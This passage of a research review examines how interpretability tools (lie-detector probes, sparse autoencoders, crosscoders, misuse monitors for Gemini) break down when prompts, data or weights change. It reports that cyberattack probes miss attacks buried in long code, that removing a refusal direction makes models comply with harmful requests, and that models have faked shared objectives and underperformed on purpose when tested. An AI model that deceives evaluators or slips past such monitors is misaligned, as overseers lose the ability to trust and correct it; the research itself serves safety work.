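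Kumar also found that changes in style, such as answering like a pirate, reduced the performance of the 27-billion-parameter model's probe to chance. Adding four styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to about 0.98 on four other styles. The activations therefore still contained a usable signal, and the original training data had been too narrow. But all of Kumar's datasets use system prompts to produce deception, so the retrained probe might still mainly detect the prompt.

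In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of lying. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first kept each answer with the system prompt that had produced it. They then put both answers under the persona's prompt, so that the prompt could no longer be used to tell which answer was false.

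Another test separated truthfulness from instruction-following. For example, the model is told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and a wrong one is in square brackets. A probe that tracks instruction-following instead of truth will score the wrong answer higher. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B, which measure how often a probe ranks a truthful answer above an untruthful one.

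| Probe's training data | Answers under their own prompts | Answers under the same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive system prompts | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same system prompt and conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
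| True and false statements about cities and translations, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe: simple facts, plus cases where the system prompt demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Because von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe's training data to make truth and obedience conflict, its perfect score in the last column is expected. The score of 0.976 is more impressive because the training data contained no personas. But some confounders remain unidentified. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but it scored only 0.171 when the answers shared a persona prompt.

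Some of the apparent failures depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant, because a user receives the same false information whatever role the model is playing. A probe that follows the persona's beliefs may be measuring something real, but it would still be a bad tool for warning users about falsehoods.

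A score far below 0.5 also suggests that the information is still there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) relays the view that context rotates and rescales the direction for truth without destroying it. Suppose that true and false statements differ by $s\,v$ in the training context, where $v$ is a direction of length 1, and by $s\,v'$ in a new context. A probe that reads along $v$ then finds a difference of

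$$s\,v\cdot v'=s\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. At 60°, half the difference remains, and at 90° none does. At larger angles the sign changes, and the probe ranks lies above truths. A researcher could reverse the scores or fit a new probe, but she would need labelled examples from the new context to know that she should.

The choice of system prompt can affect a probe's performance more than any other part of its design. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyses 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the system prompt, with smaller effects from the training data, the layer and the method of combining scores across tokens. Choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108.

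Before claiming that a probe detects lies, researchers should test it on true and false answers given under identical prompts, then on a kind of deception missing from its training data. A probe that responds only to the prompt will do no better than chance on the first test, because the prompt is the same for both answers.

### When internals predict behaviour on new inputs

Some internal measurements remain useful when the prompts change. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer a prompt correctly. In one of their five tasks, the model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and must complete it with the recipient's name. On ordinary prompts, the model works out whether the correct name came first or second, then uses this position to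 choose the name.

Their method, counterfactual simulation, starts by finding the part of the activation $V$ that stores the position. For a new prompt, they copy $V$ into runs on other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the output changes to the name in the copied position, the network has probably computed the position properly for the new prompt too. They average the result over many such runs to estimate

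$$P(Y\mid V)=\mathbb{E}_B\big[P(Y\mid V,B)\big],$$

where $Y$ is the answer and $B$ is the rest of the activation.

When Huang and colleagues changed the language of the names, the AUROC of an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt fell from 0.822 to 0.607, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.997. When they reworded the sentences, the ordinary probe fell to 0.444, below chance. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of ten such changes.

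These changes did not alter the task, whereas a persona prompt that asks the model to defend a falsehood does. The method also needs a mechanism that researchers have already found. Researchers know only part of the mechanism for MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and on familiar MMLU prompts the method did slightly worse than the model's own confidence.

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found an exception. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also properly nested, so a model could learn either to count or to check nesting. A string such as "))((" has equal numbers but isn't properly nested,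 so a model's answer to it shows which rule the model learned.

Before using such strings, Li and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads distinguished the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened, which never happens in a nested string. Models with these heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

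Li and colleagues then disabled the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected, but models with another type became better. The second type had been suppressing the rule even though it predicted the rule's use. An internal pattern can therefore reliably predict a behaviour without causing it.

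The same experiment shows how a causal test can mislead when the data change. Disabling the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had substantial effects on new strings. The sizes of the two effects were weakly correlated, at 0.24. A researcher who tested only familiar strings could easily have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Some one-layer models judged new strings by their first symbol alone, a rule they did not use on familiar strings, many of which it would have misjudged.

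The two results are compatible because they concern different predictions. Huang and colleagues predict individual answers from one model, a task where knowing the mechanism helps. Li and colleagues predict which rule a model will follow, and they know which patterns go with which rule because they compared hundreds of models. They also knew the candidate rules in advance, which is rarely possible for a large language model.

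The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), now under way, sets a much harder test in mathematical reasoning. Participants must predict from a model's internals whether it will solve altered versions of an olympiad problem it has solved. On an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the organisers' probe was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points) and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time (±10 points), where guessing would give 50%. These results are starting points for competitors, but they are far below those on simple tasks. The direct safeguard for any claimed mechanism, which these studies share, is to set aside inputs from a changed setting, predict the outputs from the mechanism, and only then run the model.

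### The same quirk from different training

To test an interpretability tool, researchers often train a model to have an unusual behaviour, or quirk, and then see whether the tool can find it. They call such a model a model organism. It is useful because they already know what the quirk is, but the way they trained the model may make the quirk unusually easy to find.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used two base models, OLMo2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion parameters each, and seven training methods. Six methods added the quirk to a finished model using example conversations, documents that implied the quirk, or pairs of preferred and rejected replies, each with and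 without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, changed part of the preference data used in post-training, so the model acquired the quirk while learning everything else.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the models with each quirk showed it at similar rates. On test prompts meant to trigger the quirk, nearly all were within six percentage points of the integrated version. They then compared four tools:

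- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations;
- activation steering, which adds the average difference between the altered and original models' activations during generation, after which another language model reads the output and guesses the quirk;
- the logit lens, which translates an activation directly into likely tokens;
- the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers.

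They also tried SAEs, but found little valid signal and left them out of the main results.

Readability varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Integrated training usually gave some of the lowest scores for activation oracles and steering. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

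The source of the training data also mattered. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the submarine models on newly generated data that matched the original rates of the quirk, the new models were generally harder to read. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but they tested this only on the cake quirk, which was already hard to find.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on replies written by models that already had a quirk. The students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified it 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the original models. The identification rate averaged 28.9% for students of teachers trained on conversations and 5.6% for students of teachers trained on preferences. The researchers suggest that unnatural text in the original training data leaves a trace that the tools detect,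 and that students lack this trace because they learn from more ordinary replies, but this explanation hasn't been tested.

These differences change what an auditor can conclude when a tool finds nothing. Suppose a tool finds a quirk in 90% of test models built with one recipe, and an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a similar quirk. If the tool finds nothing, the formula used earlier for missing latents lowers her estimate to 9%. If the tool's real detection rate for that model is 16.3%, her estimate should fall only to 46%. Researchers can't get the right rate from real frontier models because they don't know what hidden behaviours those models have.

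The results come from small models with harmless quirks, so the differences may not be the same size in large models. Models that show a quirk equally often may also still differ in other ways. Model organisms can still expose a weak tool, because one that fails on easy cases is unlikely to be reliable on hard ones, but success on the easy cases is harder to interpret.

Before trusting a tool, its developers should test it on the same quirk produced by several recipes, including student models, and report the whole range of results. They should also test it without access to the original model, because an auditor of a real model may have no suitable earlier version to compare it with. All four main comparisons used that access, and the tools generally did worse without it.

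### From tests to ordinary use

Even a simple difference between a test and ordinary use can make a monitor fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their basic linear probe missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% of attacks surrounded by large amounts of computer code.

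The probe averages its scores over all $n$ tokens in the prompt:

$$f=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w\cdot x_j.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful tokens score 4, harmless ones score −1, and an average above zero triggers an alarm. A request of 200 harmful tokens averages 4 by itself and triggers the alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens where all the others are harmless, those 200 tokens still score 4 each but barely affect the average, which is about −0.999, so the alarm doesn't trigger.

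Using the highest token scores instead causes the opposite problem, because a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly by chance. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. A better version takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts, yet it missed just 3% of long attacks and flagged about 1% of harmless long prompts. Another probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of long attacks after training on short prompts. Adding long prompts to its training reduced that to 1.3% but raised the training cost 22-fold. Kramár and colleagues found the problem because their test set included prompts as long as those the monitor would face in use.

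Other differences matter because the model may respond to them. A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. Von Klinski and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models pretended to share their developers' objectives or deliberately underperformed on evaluations. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, an internal analysis could be right about every test run but still mislead researchers about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

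A researcher could look for this recognition by training a probe to separate activations on test prompts from those on ordinary requests. A high AUROC would show that the activations differ between the two sets. But the probe might be responding to multiple-choice formats or unusually tidy wording, much as Kumar's probes responded to the system prompt. To separate recognition from format, the researcher could place the same request in a test-like setting and an ordinary one, and vary the format independently.

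Even a probe that detects recognition can't show that recognition changes behaviour. For that, the researcher could suppress the direction the probe uses and rerun the tests. Let $r_{\text{test}}$ be the rate of misbehaviour in the normal tests, $r_{\text{sup}}$ the rate with the direction suppressed, and $r_{\text{use}}$ the rate in ordinary use. Then

$$r_{\text{use}}-r_{\text{test}}=(r_{\text{sup}}-r_{\text{test}})+(r_{\text{use}}-r_{\text{sup}}).$$

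The experiment measures only the first bracket. If the three rates were 1%, 4% and 7%, that would be half of the gap between tests and use. The other half could come from different requests, longer conversations, tools, or signs of a test that the model represents in some other direction.

An increase after suppression could also mean that the intervention damaged the model, so the researcher should suppress random directions by the same amount for comparison. If the rate doesn't change, recognition may still affect behaviour. Li and colleagues found that an intervention with almost no effect on familiar inputs could have a large effect on new ones.

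The most direct way to find such an error is to measure $r_{\text{use}}$ by applying the test's criteria to a random sample of real conversations. The developer can also give a new model the opening messages of recorded conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test. Detecting rare misbehaviour would require very large samples. If a model misbehaved in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 would contain no examples about 90% of the time.

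## How does a change of context change what the dictionary misses?

A feature that was too rare in an SAE's training text to get a latent may be active all the time in a particular deployment. The SAE's error can therefore grow a great deal when the prompts change, even though the network and the dictionary stay the same.

### From a negligible omission to a large error

Suppose that all features are perpendicular and each latent represents exactly one of them. A missing feature with frequency $p$ and strength $a$ then adds $pa^2$ to the mean squared error, and a latent for it would remove exactly that amount. The best dictionary with $N$ latents therefore contains the $N$ features with the largest $pa^2$. The smallest $pa^2$ among them is the cutoff, say $10^{-6}$.

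Now take a feature for a company's internal product codes, which fires on one token in ten million of the SAE's training text, with a squared strength of 4. Its value is

$$10^{-7}\times4=4\times10^{-7},$$

which is below the cutoff, so the SAE does without it. Nobody would notice the loss on ordinary text.

The company then deploys the model with a system prompt and retrieved documents full of product codes, and the feature fires on 20% of tokens. The same omission now adds

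$$0.2\times4=0.8$$

to the mean squared error. If the total variance of the activations in the deployment is 10, that is 8 percentage points of FVU. The omission costs two million times as much as before.

Real features overlap, so an SAE can partly make up for a missing latent by using several related ones. This lowers the error below 0.8, but a researcher who reads those latents will see a mixture of other concepts instead of the single concept the network represents.

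### Web text and chat text

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, measured how much the training text affects an SAE. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used text from the Pile, which is mostly web text and other documents, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers also put the Pile passages into the model's chat format, so the two training sets differed more in content than in layout.

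| SAE's training text | FVU on conversations (active latents per token) | FVU on the Pile (active latents per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 18.8% (57) | 25.9% (71) |
| The Pile | 24.6% (75) | 19.2% (63) |

Each SAE left about six or seven percentage points more variance unexplained on the other kind of text than the SAE trained on that text did. It also used more latents, as one would expect if it were combining related features to approximate the missing ones.

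The loss was far greater for some concepts than for others. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in chat models, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction makes a model stop refusing. Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild the direction from each SAE's latents. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than one latent from the conversation SAE. The Pile SAE's closest match fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", whereas the conversation SAE had a latent that fired at the end of harmful requests. Removing that latent's direction made the model comply with harmful instructions slightly more often than removing the refusal direction did.

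Kissane and colleagues explain this by frequency. Text about harm is fairly common on the web, but instructions to do harm are too rare to justify a separate latent in the dictionary. The evidence comes from one small model, with one SAE of an older design per dataset. Still, the effect is in the direction that the $pa^2$ calculation predicts.

A latent that works well in one context may also fail in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studied whether SAE latents for Google's Gemma 2 models could indicate that a question is answerable. The latents were chosen using one kind of question. They did worse on that kind than linear probes on the full activations, and their performance on other kinds was inconsistent.

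### Dictionaries for one subject

If an SAE uses its latents for what is common in its training data, one remedy is to train it on data where the subject of interest is common. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text. They used layer-20 activations from the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions with answers, roughly 50 million tokens. They compared these SAEs with ones from Gemma Scope, which were trained on general text.

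The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every level of sparsity, and inserting their output damaged the model's predictions less. They also had latents for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope latents O'Neill and colleagues list from the same text include ones for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

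A linear map from the activation also predicted the medical SAEs' error less accurately. O'Neill and colleagues infer that the medical SAEs had learned the linear features Gemma Scope lacked, and conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature a subject requires. This conclusion goes too far, because Engels and colleagues found that the error of general SAEs also tends to become less linearly predictable as the SAEs improve, and error that a linear map can't predict may still contain medical concepts.

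It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from learning medical content. About 183,000 of the examples come from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put every example into a uniform format. They also used the entrance-exam questions to score the latents' explanations. An SAE that had partly learned the style of one exam would score well on this test but might do much worse on a doctor's notes. O'Neill and colleagues don't report results on general text, where the medical SAEs would probably do worse than Gemma Scope.

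Muhamed and colleagues tested for this problem with their specialised SAE for physics. They trained it on 13.9 million tokens of web text, which they had retrieved using 9,200 tokens of physics papers, and tested it on other physics papers and on physics questions written as instructions. When they retrieved text by meaning, the SAE beat one trained further on general web text in both tests. When they retrieved text by matching keywords, it did reasonably well on papers but poorly on instructions. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens also improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, probably because the SAE was learning the template of the papers.

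They also changed the training objective so that rare concepts would count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over $N$ examples. Muhamed and colleagues instead minimised the tilted loss

$$\frac1t\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when $t$ is very large, it is close to the worst single loss. For example, if three examples have a loss of 1 and the fourth has a loss of 9, the average is 3, but the tilted loss with $t=1$ is about 7.6. Training then works hardest on the example the SAE reconstructs badly. According to Muhamed and colleagues, the resulting latents cover more rare concepts but allow less precise control over each one.

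Specialised SAEs also helped with a practical task. Muhamed and colleagues took a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. It had been trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They removed latents that carried gender and tested the classifier on men and women of both professions. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 12.5% higher with specialised SAEs than with general ones. They used the balanced data to decide which latents to remove, so an analyst without such data might gain less.

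All these methods require someone to know the subject in advance. A hospital can train an SAE on medical text, but a developer who doesn't know what a customer's system prompt contains can't collect similar text. Very narrow training text may also cause an SAE with spare latents to split a few concepts into many niche combinations, as someone guesses in a reply in the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*.

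### When the weights change too

An earlier report by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and others, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), found that an SAE trained on the base model (the model before post-training) often fits the chat model too, even though post-training changes the network itself. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B and inserted them into the chat versions. In Mistral's chat model, the base SAE gave nearly the same loss on the Pile as an SAE trained on the chat model, though with more latents active.

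The transferred SAEs failed on a few activations with very large norms, mostly at the beginning-of-text token or at line breaks. These activations were under 1% of the total, but errors there spread to later tokens, so the researchers excluded them from most of their results. Training the base Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed the problem, whereas training a new SAE used 800 million. Transfer failed altogether on Gemma v1 2B. Post-training had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount.

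A newer study, *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the text from the effect of the weights. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They measured FVU first for the base model on web text, then for the base model on conversations, and finally for the chat model on conversations. Conversations raised FVU by about 5%, apparently in percentage points, and the chat model's weights added another 2–3%. FVU rose very little at either step for the Qwen models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in the Qwen base models' training data.

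So changing the text mattered about twice as much as changing the weights. Kissane and colleagues' results on refusal also suggest that the text matters more. An SAE trained on a base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

If a base SAE still fits the chat model, what did post-training change? Galichin and colleagues propose "feature drift", in which the network keeps its existing features but activates them in different places. They ran both versions of each model on the same tokens and kept those where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was 13–17% of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, they compared the sets of latents that the SAE activated, $S_{\text{base}}$ and $S_{\text{chat}}$, by computing

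$$\frac{|S_{\text{base}}\cap S_{\text{chat}}|}{|S_{\text{base}}\cup S_{\text{chat}}|}.$$

This overlap was only 0.1 to 0.5, so the SAE used mostly different latents for the two activations. Some of this difference may be unrelated to post-training, since any two activations this far apart will probably activate different latents.

The refusal case is more convincing. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 base-SAE latents that best distinguished harmful from harmless instructions in the chat model, and another 64 chosen the same way in the base model. The sets shared only five latents. They combined the latents in each set to approximate the refusal direction, then removed that approximation from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful instructions fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's set, but only to about 70% with the base model's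 set.

Even the better set of 64 latents rebuilt the refusal direction poorly, with a cosine similarity of 0.51, which leaves about 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. A dictionary trained on web text can therefore contain enough latents to control refusal and still lack a compact representation of it. This is consistent with Kissane and colleagues' result, where matching one latent from a dictionary trained on conversations took 32 latents from a dictionary trained on the Pile.

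### Crosscoders and false novelties

To find what training changed, a researcher can also train one dictionary on both models at once. This is the idea of the crosscoder, a model-diffing method that Lindsey and others introduced in 2024. Each latent $j$ has a single strength $f_j$, computed from both activations, but two directions, one for each model:

$$\tilde h_{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b_{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h_{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b_{\text{chat}}.$$

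If the two directions have similar lengths, both models seem to use the concept. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has length zero, the latent contributes nothing to the base model. Researchers took this as a sign that chat training had created the concept.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this inference is often wrong. The original crosscoder is charged for its latents in proportion to

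$$\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big),$$

and this charge can make a shared concept look new in two ways.

One way is complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept has strength 1.2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, that $f_j=1$, and that each unit of length costs 1. For the base model, training chooses the length $b$ that minimises

$$(0.4-b)^2+b.$$

Any positive $b$ increases the total loss, so the best choice is $b=0$. For the chat model, the best length is 0.7. The latent now looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at a third of the strength. The missing 0.4 is in the base model's reconstruction error. Here, dark matter in the reconstruction sense leads directly to a false claim about what training did.

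The other way a shared concept can appear model-specific is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent that has a direction of length 2 in each model, or with two latents, each with a direction of length 2 in only one model. If the latents activate equally strongly, the sparsity penalty is the same in both cases, so training doesn't favor the shared latent. The researchers found pairs of supposedly model-specific latents, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

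To detect shrinkage, Minder and colleagues look for the concept in the base model's error. They find the multiple $\beta$ of the chat latent that best fits this error. They then do the same for the chat model's error, after adding the latent's contribution back to it, and divide the first $\beta$ by the second. In the example above, the ratio is $0.4/1.2$, or one third. It would be zero if the concept were absent from the base model. A similar test on the reconstructions detects decoupling.

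They applied these tests to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In the original crosscoder, 3,176 latents looked exclusive to the chat model, and most failed at least one test. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text, with no penalty for length, largely avoided both problems. Fewer of its latents looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of those passed. These included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several reasons to refuse.

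Even this crosscoder missed much of what chat training had changed. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, replaced one part of it with the chat model's version, ran the rest of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's true predictions. Replacing the reconstruction and keeping the base model's error reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the opening tokens. Replacing only the error reduced it slightly more over full responses, but left more than twice as much divergence over the opening tokens. The two effects overlap, so the percentages don't add up to 100. Over a full response, the error accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as the reconstruction did.

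Context also affects model diffing. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the latents exclusive to the chat model fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. When they replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's on these tokens alone, the resulting predictions came as close to the chat model's as when they added the more chat-specific half of the latents. An analyst who compared the two models only on text without the template would miss much of this.

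A crosscoder also doesn't distinguish latents for concepts that training created from latents for old concepts that now fire in new places. Feature drift would produce many latents of the second kind, so finding a latent only in the chat model doesn't show that the model learned the concept in training.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can also compare two models without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran an original model and a fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they calculated $\bar\delta_j$, the average difference between the two models' middle-layer activations, much as Blank and colleagues did for subliminal learning.

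They then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into likely tokens, and also added $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated prompts. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "culinary". With $\bar\delta_j$ added, this model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a cake recipe.

The test used 33 model organisms, which had been fine-tuned to learn things such as false facts, bad medical advice, a love of cats or a word-guessing game. An AI agent, GPT-5, received the results and could send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to the activations. The first agent was less successful at identifying details, and only 30% of its descriptions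 scored at least 4 out of 5.

Even web text on any topic was enough to reveal the training. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues think this is because the models overfit. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. The feature's frequency in the earlier calculation then rises to nearly 1 in every context. To test this, the researchers set the fine-tuned activations along $\bar\delta_j$ back to the original model's values. This raised loss on the fine-tuning text in all three models they tried. On unrelated text, it lowered loss in two of them, as expected if the shift is harmful there. The third model's result was hard to interpret because its activations had changed so much in general.

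The traces faded when the fine-tuning text was less uniform. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one of three small models, the added text also weakened the false facts themselves. Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect of this kind with other tools and quirks, so mixing in unrelated data may not hide every kind of training.

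Ordinary chat training left few or no traces. The method therefore works best on changes narrow enough to show up in every context. If a behaviour was learned from varied data and appears only in response to the right prompt, the method would find little trace of it in the first five tokens of a random web page.

### What the error can and cannot reveal

Unfamiliar text raises an SAE's error, so a developer could use the error as an alarm that takes little compute. She would record the FVU on familiar text, then watch for a higher FVU when the model is in use. There seems to be no published test of such an alarm, but the results of Kissane and colleagues suggest that it could at least distinguish web text from conversations on average. She would need to compare texts with a similar mix of tokens, because large and small SAEs tend to fail on the same tokens, so a change in the mix could raise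 the error even when the context is not unusual.

The size of the rise isn't enough to identify its cause. In the product-code example, the mean squared error rose by 0.8 because a feature of squared strength 4 fired on 20% of tokens. A feature of squared strength 1 that fired on 80% of tokens would raise it by the same amount, and so could a thousand rare features that each contributed a little.

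The direction of the error is more informative. If the SAE's errors average to zero on familiar text, then in the deployment they average to

$$0.2\times2\,y=0.4\,y,$$

where $y$ is the direction of the missing feature and 2 is its strength. The developer could translate this average into tokens, as in the work on narrow fine-tuning, and might well see product codes. With many missing features, she would get only their weighted sum. She also couldn't tell from the direction whether the codes came from the system prompt, a retrieved document or the user, or whether fine-tuning had made the model represent them without any prompt.

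A context can also change behaviour without raising the SAE's reconstruction error enough to be noticed. Suppose the dictionary has accurate latents for complying and refusing, and a new system prompt switches one off and the other on. The SAE reconstructs both activations equally well, so the error stays the same even though the model gives the opposite answer. Galichin and colleagues saw something similar across training, when a base SAE activated mostly different latents in the chat model with only a modest rise in error. The developer could catch such a change by tracking how often each latent fires as well as the error.

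A threshold on the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) would not help if the relevant feature is both weak and missing from the dictionary. When the total variance is 10, a missing feature of squared strength 0.01 that fires on every token adds a tenth of a percentage point to the FVU, too little for any sensible threshold to detect. No latent would fire for it either, but a later layer that depends on that direction could still produce a different output.

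## Would a complete internal account capture the contextual influences?

Suppose researchers could account for every activation without error, read every feature and explain what each weight does. Their account would cover everything that shaped the probabilities in a single run, including a hidden system prompt. It would still leave out much of what an auditor wants to know, such as how the model behaves under other prompts and which training data led to its behavior.

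### The argument for yes

In a forward pass, text goes through the network's layers once, and the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. Let $H$ be the activations at every token position after some layer $\ell$. The remaining layers compute the probabilities from $H$ and their own weights $\theta_{>\ell}$ alone, so

$$p(y\mid H,\theta_{>\ell},c,x,D)=p(y\mid H,\theta_{>\ell}),$$

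where $y$ is the next token, $c$ the context, $x$ the user's message and $D$ the training data. For anyone who knows $H$ and these weights, learning the prompt or the data adds nothing to the prediction. A prompt can change the probabilities only by changing activations, and training can change them only by changing weights. A full account of both therefore leaves no influence out.

A full internal account already includes the transformations that attention builds from the prompt, because the network computes them from its activations and trained weights. One might object that these transformations make the prompt more than material for fixed weights to process. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) describe them in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*. Each attention head computes matrices called keys and values from the current tokens, and these then act as weights on other token vectors. Giunti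 and Garavaglia call them dynamic parameters and calculate that their number grows in proportion to the prompt's length, while the number of trained parameters stays constant.

The argument requires a record of the run that produced the reply, taken from the model that served it, with the full activations at every position. SAE latents are not enough without the error vector. The argument explains only the token probabilities, not the token the sampler drew or the text the user finally saw.

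### Recovering a prompt from activations

Activations can even identify a prompt that the analyst never received. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, they consider the squared distance between these activations as a function of the weights:

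$$h(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

The components of a standard transformer are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, and so is $h$. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. If a developer draws the starting weights from a continuous distribution, the probability of a collision is therefore zero. They also prove that this probability stays zero after a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps.

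Someone could still create a collision on purpose by giving two tokens the same embedding, and the proof ignores the rounding that real computers do. To check whether collisions occur in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none. A more targeted search of over 343 billion pairs per model also found none.

Their algorithm recovers the prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that activation. It keeps that token and does the same for the second, and so on. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with over an hour when the candidates were tried in random order.

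The algorithm tolerates errors smaller than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidates. An SAE's error may well be larger, so the guarantee doesn't cover a record that contains only SAE reconstructions. Recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computation, since only one prompt fits the hidden states.

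*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches how to extend the proof from activations to the full list of next-token probabilities. This extension is compatible with the earlier finding that a transcript can fail to determine a hidden system prompt, because a transcript shows only the token chosen at each step, while the full list gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

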